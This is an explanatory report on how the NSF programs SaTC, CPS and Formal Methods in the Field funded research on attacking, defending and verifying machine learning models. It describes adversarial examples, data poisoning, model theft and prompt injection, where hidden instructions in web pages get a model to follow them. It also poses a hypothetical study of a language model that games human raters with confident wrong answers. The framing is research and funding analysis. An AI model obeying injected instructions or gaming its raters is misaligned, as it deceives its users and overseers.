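# NSF cybersecurity, cyber-physical systems and formal methods grants for robust machine learning

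## The three NSF programs and the research at issue

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government agency that funds basic research across the sciences and engineering, mostly through grants to universities. Its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) is the agency's main funder of AI research. In 2023 NSF issued its first call for proposals devoted to AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. By then researchers on NSF grants had spent years attacking image classifiers, proving properties of neural networks and building learned controllers that stay within safe limits. Three older programs funded this work: Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), which covers cybersecurity and privacy; Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS), which covers computer-controlled machinery; and Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF), which covers mathematical proofs about computing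 systems.

### How an NSF grant comes about

A grant usually starts with a solicitation, NSF's published call for proposals. The solicitation sets the topics, budgets and rules of a competition and has a number such as NSF 19-603, where the first two digits give the year. Researchers then have at least 90 days to write a proposal, according to NSF. The proposal goes to a program officer, a scientist or engineer at the agency who runs the competition. The officer can return it without review if it breaks the rules. Otherwise the officer sends it to outside experts, who review it separately, meet as a panel, or both.

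Reviewers judge each proposal on two criteria defined in NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*: intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). NSF can still reject a proposal with only "excellent" ratings and fund one with mixed ratings, because the program officer also considers how risky the idea is, whether a new field needs more people, and what the program already funds. The program officer recommends an award, the division director approves it, and a grants officer, the only person in the chain who can commit the government's money, issues it. NSF aims to answer applicants within six months. On average, lead researchers submit 2.3 proposals for every award they get.

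Because the program officer has latitude, a program's projects can drift toward a new subject, such as attacks on neural networks, before anybody rewrites the program's description.

The grants made before 2023 went through this process when most proposals needed at least three external reviewers. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that NSF cut the minimum to two reviewers in a staff memo of December 2025, and that in some cases only one of them has to come from outside the agency. In the memo, NSF blamed a 43-day government shutdown, a backlog of unreviewed proposals and a much smaller staff.

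NSF publishes an abstract for each award, and anyone studying what a program funded has to rely heavily on these abstracts. In a notice, NSF said the abstract "describes the project and justifies the expenditure of Federal funds." Under new guidelines in 2014, the nontechnical part must also explain how the project serves the national interest, according to AERA's *NSF Releases New Accountability and Transparency Practices* (2014). Abstracts are therefore good evidence of what a team set out to do and why NSF thought taxpayers should care, but weak evidence of what the team found. The results are in the papers, and NSF's *Award Search Overview* mentions that the public database includes publications listed as resulting from an award.

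### Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace

Counting its predecessors, SaTC is the oldest of the three programs. In early 2004 researchers were applying under NSF's *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation*, which sought computer systems "less vulnerable to attack and abuse." Its grants ran from about $150,000 a year for a single investigator or small group to $2 million a year for a center. NSF issued the last Cyber Trust call, *Cyber Trust (CT)* (2007), on December 20. Trustworthy Computing replaced Cyber Trust for fiscal year 2009, with up to $45 million a year. NSF's *CISE Cross-Cutting Programs* was a joint call for Trustworthy Computing and two unrelated programs. Both predecessors belonged to CISE.

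SaTC replaced Trustworthy Computing in fiscal year 2012. CCC Blog's *NSF Holds Secure and Trustworthy Computing (SaTC) Webinar* (2011) reported that the change took NSF's cybersecurity funding beyond CISE for the first time, bringing in the directorates for the social sciences and for mathematics and physical sciences. (A later budget document, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, dates SaTC from fiscal year 2014. That is the start of an agency-wide budget line; Marzullo (2012), in *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan*, confirms 2012 for the program itself.)

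The first call, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, offered up to $50 million in total. Small projects could receive up to $500,000, medium ones up to $1.2 million, and "Frontier" projects, meant for several universities working together, up to $10 million. In its *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* call for fiscal year 2017, NSF expected to make 50 small awards, 25 medium ones and 3 large ones, plus about 10 for education. A small award suits one or two professors and at least one student or postdoc for up to three years, so a typical SaTC project is closer in scale to a doctoral thesis than to an institute. The program took its present name, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, in December 2024, and its research grants are now limited to $1.2 million.

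### Cyber-Physical Systems

CPS began with a call numbered NSF 08-611, with proposals due on February 27, 2009. CISE and the Directorate for Engineering ran it jointly, according to *CPS*, Gill's (2010) talk on the program's first year. A cyber-physical system tightly joins computation to physical machinery; the examples in the first call, NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, include collision avoidance, robotic surgery and automated traffic control. NSF said that engineers lacked a common theory for such systems. Computer scientists reason with discrete mathematics and engineers mostly with continuous mathematics, so nobody could guarantee by design that the combination was safe. Manufacturers relied on testing instead, which was becoming unmanageable as systems grew. According to NSF, certification already accounted for more than half of total system cost, and fear of side effects held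 back even small software changes. The program was therefore concerned with safety from the start, though its founders mostly had hand-designed controllers in mind.

The agency expected to spend about $30 million on 30 to 40 awards in that first competition, an average of $750,000 to $1 million each. Small projects could receive up to $200,000 a year for three years, and large ones up to $1 million a year for five. By 2013 NSF had added a Frontier class of $1 million to $7 million. In July 2025 NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), a combined call for computing research, replaced the separate CPS solicitation. The program continues under that call, and its current description, NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, lists safe learning and the verification of systems that integrate AI among its topics.

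### Formal Methods in the Field

Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) is the youngest of the three programs and by far the smallest. Formal methods are techniques, based on mathematics and logic, for stating exactly what a system should do and proving that it does so. They had worked well for hardware and some kinds of software, but many other areas of computing had no community using them. NSF's first FMitF call, with proposals due in May 2018, tried to fix this by requiring every proposal to include at least one investigator from formal methods and at least one from a short list of other fields. Machine learning was on that list, and FMitF is the only one of the three programs whose founding call named it as a target.

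NSF planned about eight awards of up to $1 million in the first round of *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*. It lowered the cap to $750,000 in the second round and raised it again in the last, which had $10.5 million a year for about nine research awards and some smaller ones. The last call's final listed deadline was in February 2026. NSF has since archived the call and has named no successor on its page.

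From here on, "core programs" means SaTC, CPS and FMitF. In NSF's own documents, the phrase refers to the standing programs of CISE's individual divisions. One of those, Software and Hardware Foundations, also funds formal methods.

### The basic terms

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a neural network that reads road signs correctly in thousands of ordinary photographs could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign after somebody puts a few strips of tape on it. The intent matters because a defense has to work against the worst arrangement of tape an adversary can find. Mud might fool the network too, but a defense against mud only has to handle the mud that roads normally produce.

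How well a defense works therefore depends on the attacker. A *threat model* is an explicit statement of what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. In the stop sign example, one might assume that the attacker can put tape on the sign but cannot access the car's computer, has no copy of the network, and wants the car to drive through the junction. If the attacker does have a copy, he can test attacks on it until one works, and a defense that looked solid may fail. *Robustness* means that a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are under attack or differ from its training data, and a claim of robustness means little without a threat model.

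A *specification* is a precise property to be proved about a system. For a microwave oven, it might be that the oven never runs while the door is open. *Verification* is the proof that the specification holds in every case. Someone testing the oven could open the door at a hundred different moments and still miss a fault, whereas verification proves that no sequence of button presses and door movements, including those nobody thought to try, can make it run with the door open.

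For a neural network, a common specification concerns small changes to a single input. Write *f* for a network that assigns labels to images, *x* for one image and ε for a small number. The property is that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel value differs from that in *x* by more than ε.

Testing cannot establish this because there are too many variants to check. A color image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3 to the power 3,072 variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A verifier has to analyze the whole set at once. Even then, the theorem covers only what the formula describes. This specification allows small changes to every pixel, but tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so a network could satisfy the specification and still misclassify the taped sign.

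A *learning-enabled system* is a system, often a physical one, in which a trained model makes some of the decisions. One example is a car that stays in its lane by passing camera images through a neural network. Proofs are harder here because each steering decision changes the next camera image, and small errors can build up. The specification is also different, since the car must stay on the road even if the network mislabels some frames.

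### Two senses of "safety-relevant"

Whether these programs funded AI safety research before 2023 depends on the definition of "AI safety", and people who disagree may only be defining it differently.

In the broad sense, safety-relevant work is research that makes learned systems fail less often or less badly under attack, in new conditions or when they control machines. All the examples above qualify. A project that trains a neural network to detect malware uses machine learning for security rather than securing machine learning, so it qualifies only if the team also studies how malware authors could fool the detector or otherwise makes the detector more reliable. This distinction is important for SaTC because the program funds both kinds of project and their abstracts can look alike.

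Safety-relevant work, in the narrow sense, is research on highly capable AI systems that pursue unintended goals or escape human oversight. This would include testing whether a model behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being monitored, but not proving that a drone's learned controller avoids walls, even though such a proof could help protect people nearby.

One reason to count the broad work, even for a reader who mainly cares about the narrow problem, is that its methods can be reused. Someone who knows how to search for a model's worst-case behavior, or how to prove a bound on it, has skills that a study of more capable systems will need. However, the broad work usually starts from a specification that someone can write down, such as "stay in the lane" or "keep the same label." Nobody has a comparable formula for "pursues the goals its designers intended," and an oversight failure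 need not involve an attacker or an unusual input. How much the broad work helps with the narrow problem depends on particular results, so it is better to count the two separately than to settle the question by definition.

### Which papers belong to which program

This report credits a paper to a program only if the paper's acknowledgements or NSF's records list an award made under that program. A professor may publish ten papers a year while holding a SaTC grant, a defense contract and a gift from a technology company, so it would be wrong to credit all ten to SaTC because of the grant alone.

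The rule is workable because NSF's terms require publications that come out of a grant to acknowledge it by number, in set wording. Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer* (2026) reproduces that wording for researchers on one such grant. Readers can use the number to find the award record, which identifies the program.

The rule excludes some research that a looser count would include. *Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation* (Amla, 2019), a program director's survey of what the agency was funding, lists an award to improve Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, and another for redesigning networks so that they are easier to verify. Both look like FMitF projects, but they were funded by Software and Hardware Foundations, so they fall outside the core programs even though the work is safety-relevant in the broad sense.

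The rule's first weakness is that most papers name several funders. NSF provides a second wording for such cases, "supported in part by," which doesn't specify how large the part was. An award that paid for a student's whole doctorate and one that covered a month of a professor's summer salary can be acknowledged in the same words. Authors also have some incentive to name grants generously, since a paper that names a grant is evidence that the grant was productive. A count under this rule therefore shows how many papers a program helped to pay for, but not how many would have gone unwritten without it. Adding up the counts of several funders would also count many papers more than once.

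## What the calls for proposals asked for and excluded

NSF's solicitations describe what it hopes to fund, so they are good evidence of when the agency began to see trained models as something that needs protection or proof. In 2018 NSF listed machine learning in the first FMitF call as a field that lacked formal methods, and in 2019 it added attacks on models to the SaTC topics. CPS had focused on safety since it began, and NSF added learning to that program as another way to build a controller.

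The exclusions left no obvious place in the core programs for research on models that misbehave when nobody is attacking them and no physical machine depends on them. Much safety-relevant work, in the narrow sense, is of this kind.

(The year in a call's number is the fiscal year, which starts in October, so NSF 22-517 came out in October 2021.)

### Attacks on models in the SaTC calls

In NSF 17-576, the SaTC call for fiscal year 2018, the topic closest to robust machine learning is "Data science." NSF asked for techniques that analyze data to assess and predict security problems, and for secure infrastructure for managing, searching and publishing data. Machine learning could be a tool for either purpose, but NSF did not mention attacks on the model itself. A year later, NSF 18-572 had almost the same text.

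Researchers could still propose work on the omitted subject, because NSF wrote in both calls that topics "include, but are not limited to" those listed. The neighboring topic of intrusion detection also covered malicious attacks on datasets and algorithms, a description that fits tampering with training data. NSF funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a multi-university center that studies attacks on models, before the SaTC text named that subject.

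Starting with NSF 18-572, however, every applicant had to choose one to three keywords that matched the listed topics and justify them in a separate part of the proposal. NSF returned proposals that lacked keywords without reviewing them. A researcher who wanted to study adversarial examples in 2018 therefore had to choose a topic that did not mention them, and could not be sure that the reviewers would know the subject.

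That changed with NSF 19-603. NSF renamed the topic "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and extended it to the "robustness and risks of the methods themselves." The new text follows a model through its life:

- During training, an attacker can tamper with the examples that the model learns from (data poisoning).
- After deployment, he can feed it "adversarial instances," another name for adversarial examples.
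- When other people reuse the model, they may inherit its flaws. NSF listed reuse without explaining it, but this is the likely concern.

NSF also listed attacks on privacy, such as model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer its structure or training data. The important addition for verification was "forensic and formal methods" for auditing and verifying models, datasets and individual classification decisions where security and privacy are at stake. A project to prove that certain changes to a virus cannot fool a neural malware detector would have fit that description almost exactly. NSF raised the possibility that making models more transparent could make them easier to exploit.

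In its notes on the revision, NSF described all this as additional information about topic areas. The call offered $53 million, with another $15 million for Frontier awards under a separate solicitation, and the $68 million total was the same as in each of the two previous calls. Research on attacks against models was now more clearly eligible for funding, but it had to compete for the existing budget with cryptography, hardware security, online misinformation and everything else that SaTC covers.

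Later calls changed the topic less. In NSF 22-517, NSF kept adversarial threats in training, deployment and reuse but dropped data poisoning and adversarial instances as examples. It added membership inference (working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data) and put more weight on whether people can interpret a model. In NSF 24-504, it added one sentence on generative AI, covering its use to improve security, the risks it poses to security, and the security of the generative systems themselves. A project on people who trick a chatbot into ignoring its instructions would come under the last of these.

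For SaTC 2.0, NSF 25-515 replaced sixteen topics with five broad ones, including "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence." NSF's examples for this topic are attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, the responsible use of AI to detect and respond to attacks, and privacy-preserving machine learning. AI is more prominent than before, but the description is narrower and no longer mentions auditing models, verifying them or making them interpretable. Formal methods appear under another topic, "Foundations," with no reference to AI. NSF tells applicants not to treat the topics as exclusive, so a team could still combine formal methods with AI.

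Two rules that apply across all SaTC topics also became stricter. The first is that under NSF 17-576, applicants had to describe a threat model "when appropriate," but by NSF 22-517 every proposal needed a clear description of a threat model or a specific risk. This adds little work for researchers who study adversarial examples, since they need a threat model anyway, but it is a bigger obstacle for those who study failures without attackers.

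The other rule concerns offensive research. For years NSF discouraged projects that were mainly about offensive techniques and could harm existing computer infrastructure. In NSF 25-515 it declared projects that focus primarily on offensive techniques out of scope, "especially" where they could do such harm. This matters for machine learning because researchers find out which defenses work largely by trying to break them. In the same call, NSF says it prefers research whose results hold up against "strong, adaptive attackers," which a team can hardly show without building such attacks. The rule therefore probably allows attacks used to test a defense or understand a weakness, and excludes proposals that would only produce attacks.

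### Machine learning in the FMitF calls

NSF invited proposals for proofs about machine learning more than a year before it added attacks on models to SaTC's topics. The first FMitF call, NSF 18-536, included machine learning as one of four eligible fields, along with computer networks, operating and distributed systems, and "cyber-human systems," in which people and computers work closely together. NSF said it included machine learning because the "sheer complexity" of the algorithms and their applications makes it hard to ensure that they are correct.

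The agency suggested work on this problem through programming languages and compilers for more robust machine learning, and through verification techniques that could provide assurances of "safety, correctness, and fairness." It was also interested in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification, and hoped that synthesis and machine learning would improve each other. FMitF could thus also fund machine learning for formal methods, such as a project that used a neural network to speed up a theorem prover. Such a project is relevant to safety only if the prover is then used on learned systems. As with SaTC, a "machine learning" label on an award is not enough to tell which kind of project it was.

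NSF repeated the machine learning paragraph almost word for word in NSF 18-596 and NSF 19-613 but changed the other fields it listed. NSF 18-596 added hybrid and dynamical systems, in which a digital controller acts on a physical process that changes continuously. NSF 19-613 replaced these with embedded systems, which are computers built into larger devices. In the next call, NSF 20-613, machine learning was still one of five named fields, but people from other fields could apply if they made a strong case that their field needed formal methods and did not yet have them.

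After that, machine learning gradually lost its special position. NSF 22-618 opened the program to any area of computing. It kept machine learning as a priority but dropped the paragraph explaining what NSF wanted from it. NSF 24-509 dropped the priority list too and mentioned machine learning only as background, once in an account of the program's original fields and once in a remark that many critical applications depend on it. That remark also warned that systems without safety guarantees could have "potentially catastrophic consequences," a phrase absent from the same passage in the first call. NSF did not explain why it stopped singling out machine learning. One plausible reason is that by 2023 verification researchers were already interested in neural networks and no longer needed the encouragement.

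### Learning in the CPS calls

The wording matters less in CPS. From the first call, NSF wanted engineers to be able to guarantee a system's safety in advance, and that demand applies both to controllers designed by hand and to those learned from data. By the 2021 call, NSF 21-551, the agency listed machine learning, including real-time learning for control, as a core research area alongside autonomy, safety and verification. The current description also names safe learning. The program now has two tracks, CPS-FR for foundations and CPS-CIR for connected communities. Research on safe learned controllers fits best in CPS-FR because it is about general methods.

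The other two programs could also cover learned controllers. From NSF 17-576 to NSF 24-504, SaTC had a separate topic on the security and privacy of cyber-physical systems, which included using a system's physics to protect it. For example, a car's computer could reject a speed reading that implies impossible acceleration. When NSF added hybrid systems to FMitF in NSF 18-596, it described the mathematical difficulty that CPS had been founded to address. Models of such systems combine discrete steps with differential equations, and proofs of safety, stability and robustness have to handle both at once.

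### What NSF planned to spend

The figures below are NSF's plans, which always depended on its appropriation and, in FMitF, on the quality of the proposals.

| Call | Program | Planned funding | Planned awards | Largest research grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 17-576 | SaTC | $68 million a year | 87 | $10 million |
| NSF 18-572 | SaTC | $68 million a year | 93 | $1.2 million |
| NSF 19-603 | SaTC | $53 million a year, plus $15 million for Frontier awards | 73, without Frontier awards | $1.2 million, without Frontier awards |
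| NSF 22-517 | SaTC | $69 million a year | 90 | $1.2 million |
| NSF 24-504 | SaTC | $69 million a year | 90 | $1.2 million |
| NSF 25-515 | SaTC 2.0 | $60 million a year | 75 | $1.2 million |
| NSF 18-536 | FMitF | $8 million | 8 | $1 million |
| NSF 18-596 | FMitF | $10 million | 22 | $750,000 |
| NSF 19-613 | FMitF | $10 million | 22 | $750,000 |
| NSF 22-618 | FMitF | $10 million | 22 | $750,000 |
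| NSF 24-509 | FMitF | $10.5 million | 18 | $1 million |

(In NSF 24-504 the agency's breakdown of the 90 awards by type adds up to only 75, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake.)

None of these budgets reserved money for machine learning. SaTC was six to seven times the size of FMitF for most of this period, but it didn't necessarily spend more on securing or verifying models, because machine learning was one of many topics in SaTC and one of only four or five fields in FMitF.

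The increase in FMitF awards from 8 to 22 is also less significant than it appears, because ten of the 22 were small grants of up to $100,000 for making existing research tools usable by other people. The other 12 were research awards of up to $750,000, or $9 million at most. In the last call, NSF 24-509, NSF planned nine research awards of up to $1 million, again $9 million at most. The extra half million dollars went to larger tool grants and a new track for teaching materials. Researchers hoping to verify neural networks could therefore apply for larger grants in the last call, but there were fewer of them, and more fields were competing because the program had opened to all of computing.

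### Where each program draws the line

NSF states the boundary of SaTC most clearly in NSF 25-515. The program is about trust "in the face of malicious intent." NSF suggests another CISE program for proposals in which security and malice are only a small part. For proposals about reliability or resilience in general that involve no "malicious or deceptive threats," it recommends CISE's general programs, FMitF or CPS.

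From the first call to the last, FMitF required each project to advance both formal methods and the field to which the team applied them. This excluded projects that only ran existing verification tools on a new kind of network, because they would not advance formal methods. It also excluded theory that did not address a realistic problem. In NSF 18-536 and NSF 18-596, NSF warned that it would return out-of-scope proposals without review. FMitF had one deadline a year, so a team that misjudged the scope could have to wait a year to apply again.

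In the second call, NSF accepted security work "as part of a more general effort to ensure correctness and reliability," but excluded work on protection against specific vulnerabilities or attacks. The first call had no such exclusion. The exclusion makes sense as a division of labor with SaTC, even though NSF had justified FMitF partly by citing a 2015 workshop on formal methods for security and cited it again in the second call. Three program directors, Nina Amla, Dan Cosley and Sol Greenspan, were contacts for both NSF 18-596 and NSF 18-572, so the people responsible for FMitF knew what SaTC would take. The rule still left room for work that considered adversaries. A year later, in NSF 19-613, NSF asked for methods to verify that embedded systems stay robust under "noise and malicious behavior."

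CPS has the simplest requirement, which is that the computation must be part of a physical system, such as a machine, vehicle, body or power grid. A project can be about learning, control, networking or several of these, but CPS excludes it if it has no physical system.

### Four test proposals

The rules are easier to judge on examples. The four below are invented.

A team might want to train a network to read road signs and prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter the label, assuming the attacker has a copy of the network. Such a proposal has fit SaTC well since NSF 19-603, because it has an attacker, a threat model and a formal method for verifying a model. Even before that, the team could have applied under one of the broader topics.

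The team could also have applied to FMitF, depending on how it described its work. From the second call on, the project was out of scope if presented as a defense against one kind of attack. The same main theorem was in scope if the team presented the project as a general method for proving that networks behave correctly, with resistance to attack as one of the results. The team would also have needed an investigator from each side and a new contribution to both. NSF did not accept FMitF proposals that were substantially similar to others it was already considering.

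**A detector of unfamiliar inputs, with no attacker.** A hospital's neural network learned to read X-rays from one manufacturer's machines. A team wants it to recognize images unlike its training data and pass them to a doctor. This work is relevant to safety in the broad sense, but under the SaTC 2.0 rule NSF would direct the team elsewhere because nobody is trying to fool the network. The older wording in NSF 22-517 might have let the team qualify, since it allowed a "specific risk" in place of a threat model. But the risk had to be to "privacy, security, or trustworthy cyberspace," and a new X-ray machine would be hard to describe that way.

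The project would have fit FMitF only if the team had new mathematics for guaranteeing how the detector behaves, and many useful detectors are supported by measurements instead of proofs. It would not have fit CPS, because a network that sends images to a doctor doesn't control a physical system. If the team used the same detector to slow down a self-driving car in unfamiliar surroundings, the project would clearly fit CPS. The algorithm could be identical in both cases, so whether the project fits CPS depends on the application and has little to do with the safety problem.

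**A neural controller for an insulin pump.** The network reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose, and the team wants to prove that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a dangerous level. This is the easiest of the four proposals to place, because CPS was designed for this kind of project. FMitF would also have been suitable if the proof required new methods, because the pump makes discrete decisions while the body changes continuously, a combination NSF described under hybrid systems. SaTC would be relevant only if the team worried about somebody tampering with the sensor or the pump. Even then, NSF suggests in NSF 25-515 that proposals about well-understood security problems in a specific domain may belong in CPS or in NSF's smart health program.

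A company trains a language model to write answers that human raters score highly. The model learns to write confident, well-organized answers, which get high scores even when they are wrong. A team wants to study when this happens and how to prevent it. This is safety-relevant in the narrow sense because it is a mild case of a system pursuing an unintended goal.

SaTC requires a threat, and this project has no attacker. An applicant could argue that the SaTC 2.0 rule excludes only work that lacks "malicious or deceptive threats," and that a model that misleads its raters is arguably deceptive. This argument is not absurd, but it is risky, because NSF's examples under the AI topic concern people who attack AI systems or use them to attack others, defenses against such people, and privacy. If the team changed the project to study outsiders who pay raters to corrupt the scores, it would fit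 SaTC as a case of data poisoning, but it would no longer be the project the team wanted to do.

FMitF had no rule against language models, but the team would have needed a specification, and nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" as a formula that a verifier can check. Part of the problem might have qualified, such as a theorem about which scoring rules a model can exploit. The proposal did not fit CPS because it involved no physical system, and as a whole it fit none of the three programs.

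### Could other NSF money take the rest?

One could reply that three specialized programs need not cover everything, because CISE's general programs fund research across computing. NSF recommends them to applicants whom SaTC 2.0 turns away. These programs now share one call, Future Computing Research (NSF 25-543). According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, projects under it can receive up to $1 million over four years, and typical ones get $150,000 to $250,000 a year. That is enough for the X-ray detector and probably for the language model study, as long as the team does not need to train very large models itself. A professor at the start of their career could also apply for NSF's CAREER award and choose the topic freely.

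This reply is convincing for broad work. Amla listed six NSF programs that supported formal methods in 2019, including the general Software and Hardware Foundations program, which funded neural network verification outside FMitF. So the test proposals that did not fit the core programs may still have had a chance at NSF.

It is weaker for the narrow work. When NSF names a topic instead of just allowing proposals on it, researchers who had not considered it start writing proposals, and program officers have a reason to look for reviewers who understand it. In a general competition, a proposal to study language models that game their objectives competes with more established subjects, and the panel may never have thought about the problem. CAREER awards don't fully solve this, because a particular program still has to review the proposal, and a professor can win only one. NSF issued a separate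 call for safe learning-enabled systems in 2023, which suggests that somebody at the agency also thought the existing competitions were not enough.

However, a topic's absence from a call is weak evidence that the program didn't fund it. NSF funded a center on attacks against models while the SaTC call still didn't mention such attacks. Explicit exclusions are stronger evidence, and they made up most of the obstacles to funding work on models that misbehave without an attacker or a physical system.

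### The programs in late 2026

SaTC 2.0 is open. The next target date is January 25, 2027, and the expected funding is still $60 million, according to the federal government's listing of the call, which NSF (2024) posted in December 2024 and last updated on October 5, 2026. Researchers can apply at any time, but a proposal that misses the target date may miss a panel meeting.

NSF announced in July 2025 that it had paused education proposals to the program, and it now directs applicants to a scholarship and training program for AI and cybersecurity and to its program in computing education research. NSF had planned about 15 education awards out of 75, mostly capped at $500,000. The pause could free roughly $7 million for research if total funding stays the same, but NSF has not said it will use the money this way.

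FMitF is closed, at least for now. By July 2026, NSF had archived the program page without giving a reason or naming a successor.

It is unclear whether FMitF has ended, merged into another program or is waiting for a new call. A merger in practice is plausible, since NSF moved CPS into the combined computing call in July 2025, and that call includes Software and Hardware Foundations, which also funds formal methods.

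Researchers in formal methods therefore still have somewhere to apply, but they no longer have a budget of about $10 million a year set aside for their subject or a rule requiring them to find a partner in another field.

CPS remains a program after the reorganization, but without its own solicitation. If the combined call's $1 million ceiling also applies to CPS, the program can no longer make awards on the scale of the old Frontier awards, which ran to $7 million.

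In the SaTC 2.0 solicitation (NSF 25-515), NSF still recommends FMitF to researchers whose work on reliability involves no attacker, but the FMitF page is archived as of late 2026.

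## What the award records show

In October 2018, NSF announced the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a $10 million center to study attacks on models. It was funded through a SaTC competition whose call did not mention such attacks. The center was one of more than 225 new SaTC projects worth $78.2 million in total. It received about an eighth of the money, and the other projects averaged roughly $300,000.

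### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

The center's researchers divided their work by type of attack, according to the abstract that NSF published with the lead award:

- Attacks on a trained model. The team would build defenses against adversarial examples, find formal ways to measure how robust a model is, and work out what attacks cost and where they stop working.
- Attacks during training. Here the aim was to measure how well a model withstands corrupted training data, and to develop training methods that resist the corruption.
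- Abuses of machine learning. This covered people who use generative models to produce fake content. It also covered model theft, in which someone copies a model by sending it questions and studying the answers.

All three are relevant to safety in the broad sense, but they deal with deliberate harm, and the plan did not cover models that go wrong on their own. Patrick McDaniel, the center's director, told Penn State that he wanted "a new science of safe machine learning," by which he meant that nobody should be able to exploit the technology to hurt its users.

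Six universities took part in the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning: Penn State, Stanford, Wisconsin, Virginia, UC Berkeley and UC San Diego. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the number as seven but names only these six. NSF's announcement and the center's poster, *End-to-end Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, list the same six. Penn State named seven lead researchers, two of them at Stanford, so UC San Diego's figure may be a count of researchers rather than universities.

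Penn State put the grant's total at $9.98 million, which NSF split into a separate award for each university. One copy of the record for Penn State's share, award 1805310, lists $2,954,421. Penn State's own database lists $4,971,520 for what looks like the same award. The amounts probably differ because NSF pays large grants in installments and the copies date from different years.

NSF later awarded Wisconsin $3,366,846 under number 2343611. The record, NSF's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems*, has the same abstract, a start date of October 2022 and an end date that NSF moved from September 2024 to September 2026. Adding this award to the larger Penn State figure gives $8.3 million before counting Stanford, Virginia or the two California campuses. Some of the Wisconsin money may be Penn State's share under a new number, in which case the sum counts it twice. The announced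 total of $9.98 million is safer to use than a sum of the individual records.

### Smaller SaTC awards on attacks and defenses

SaTC had probably funded work on the subject before the center. In September 2016 NSF gave the University of Virginia $494,884 to study how attackers evade classifiers such as malware detectors. The team planned to simulate the attacker with evolutionary search, which makes random changes to an input, keeps the most successful ones and repeats. A designer could then see how quickly a classifier's performance falls as the attack improves. In the second half of the project, the classifier and the simulated attacker would each improve in response to the other. The grant's subject and program officer suggest that it came from SaTC. The officer, Wei-Shinn Ku, also handled the SaTC award below.

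That award went to Georgia Tech in August 2017. NSF provided $1,216,000 over four years to study attacks on the machine learning tools that security companies use to find malware. The team planned to draw part of its theory from "machine teaching," the study of how to choose examples that lead a learner to a desired result. An attacker who poisons training data also has to choose such examples, but the desired result is harmful. The team also planned to test its attacks and defenses on real malware.

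Intel gave Georgia Tech $1.5 million in 2016 for a research center on the same subject as the university's NSF project. Georgia Tech (2017) credited the center's work with helping the team find the project's main questions.

Ting Wang's project, *Attack-Agnostic Defenses against Adversarial Inputs in Learning Systems*, also began in August 2017, with a $498,315 NSF award. Attackers usually change an input as little as possible to avoid notice. Wang proposed to use this and similar regularities to detect adversarial examples and recover their correct labels, whatever attack produced them. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to evade it by making a larger change than necessary, and Wang planned to study such countermeasures too.

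Three more projects started in August and September 2018, just before the center. The MIT project, NSF's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, was in SaTC's "Small" class, which had a ceiling of $500,000. It had three parts:

1. The theory of how much harder it is to learn a robust model than an ordinary one.
2. The strengths and limits of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to resist.
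3. Networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. One idea was to use fewer nonlinear operations, since each of these can force a verifier to split its problem into more cases.

The third part shows that a security program was funding neural network verification about a year before NSF added formal methods for models to the SaTC call.

In NSF's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI*, Columbia and New York University (NYU) took a software engineering approach, proposing four tools to be tested together on a self-driving system. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which a network misbehaves. BadNets builds networks with known hidden faults, so the team can check whether DeepXplore finds them. SafetyNets is for customers who run a network on someone else's computers and want to verify the execution. VisualBackProp is a visual aid for debugging. According to NYU Tandon's *Seeking a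 New Element in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the grant was worth $900,000 over three years.

The team wanted to find accidental flaws as well as planted ones, and NYU Tandon mentioned recent crashes of autonomous cars as a reason. Although SaTC's calls appear to require a threat in every project, in practice the program could fund some research on failures without an attacker if the same project also studied attacks.

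A four-year project at Carnegie Mellon, NSF's *Using machine learning to build more resilient and transparent computer systems*, is harder to classify. The researchers wanted to train neural networks to behave like hackers and then attack those networks to learn how to protect ordinary computer systems, which is machine learning for security. But they also needed better ways to deceive networks under realistic constraints and to extract explanations of how networks classify things, and those results would help people who secure models. The project therefore belongs in the broad count, but only for part of its budget.

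By 2025 researchers were applying the same approach to language models. NSF's *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks* is a SaTC project that runs from October 2025 to September 2029. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The attack works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The team compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as a database command. The team plans to prevent, detect and trace the source of prompt injection attacks. Penn State and Duke each list the project, and one part is worth up to $220,000, according to NSF.

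Another new NSF award, worth up to $508,000 and running to July 2030, funds research on models that keep to their safety guidelines when people try to trick them. The researchers also want formal guarantees for autonomous agents built from several subsystems, including rules about which subsystem may trust which. This work is closer to the narrow sense of safety than anything else in this group, although its main concern is still attackers. The public listing does not name a program, so the award can't count toward SaTC.

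### Learned control in the CPS awards

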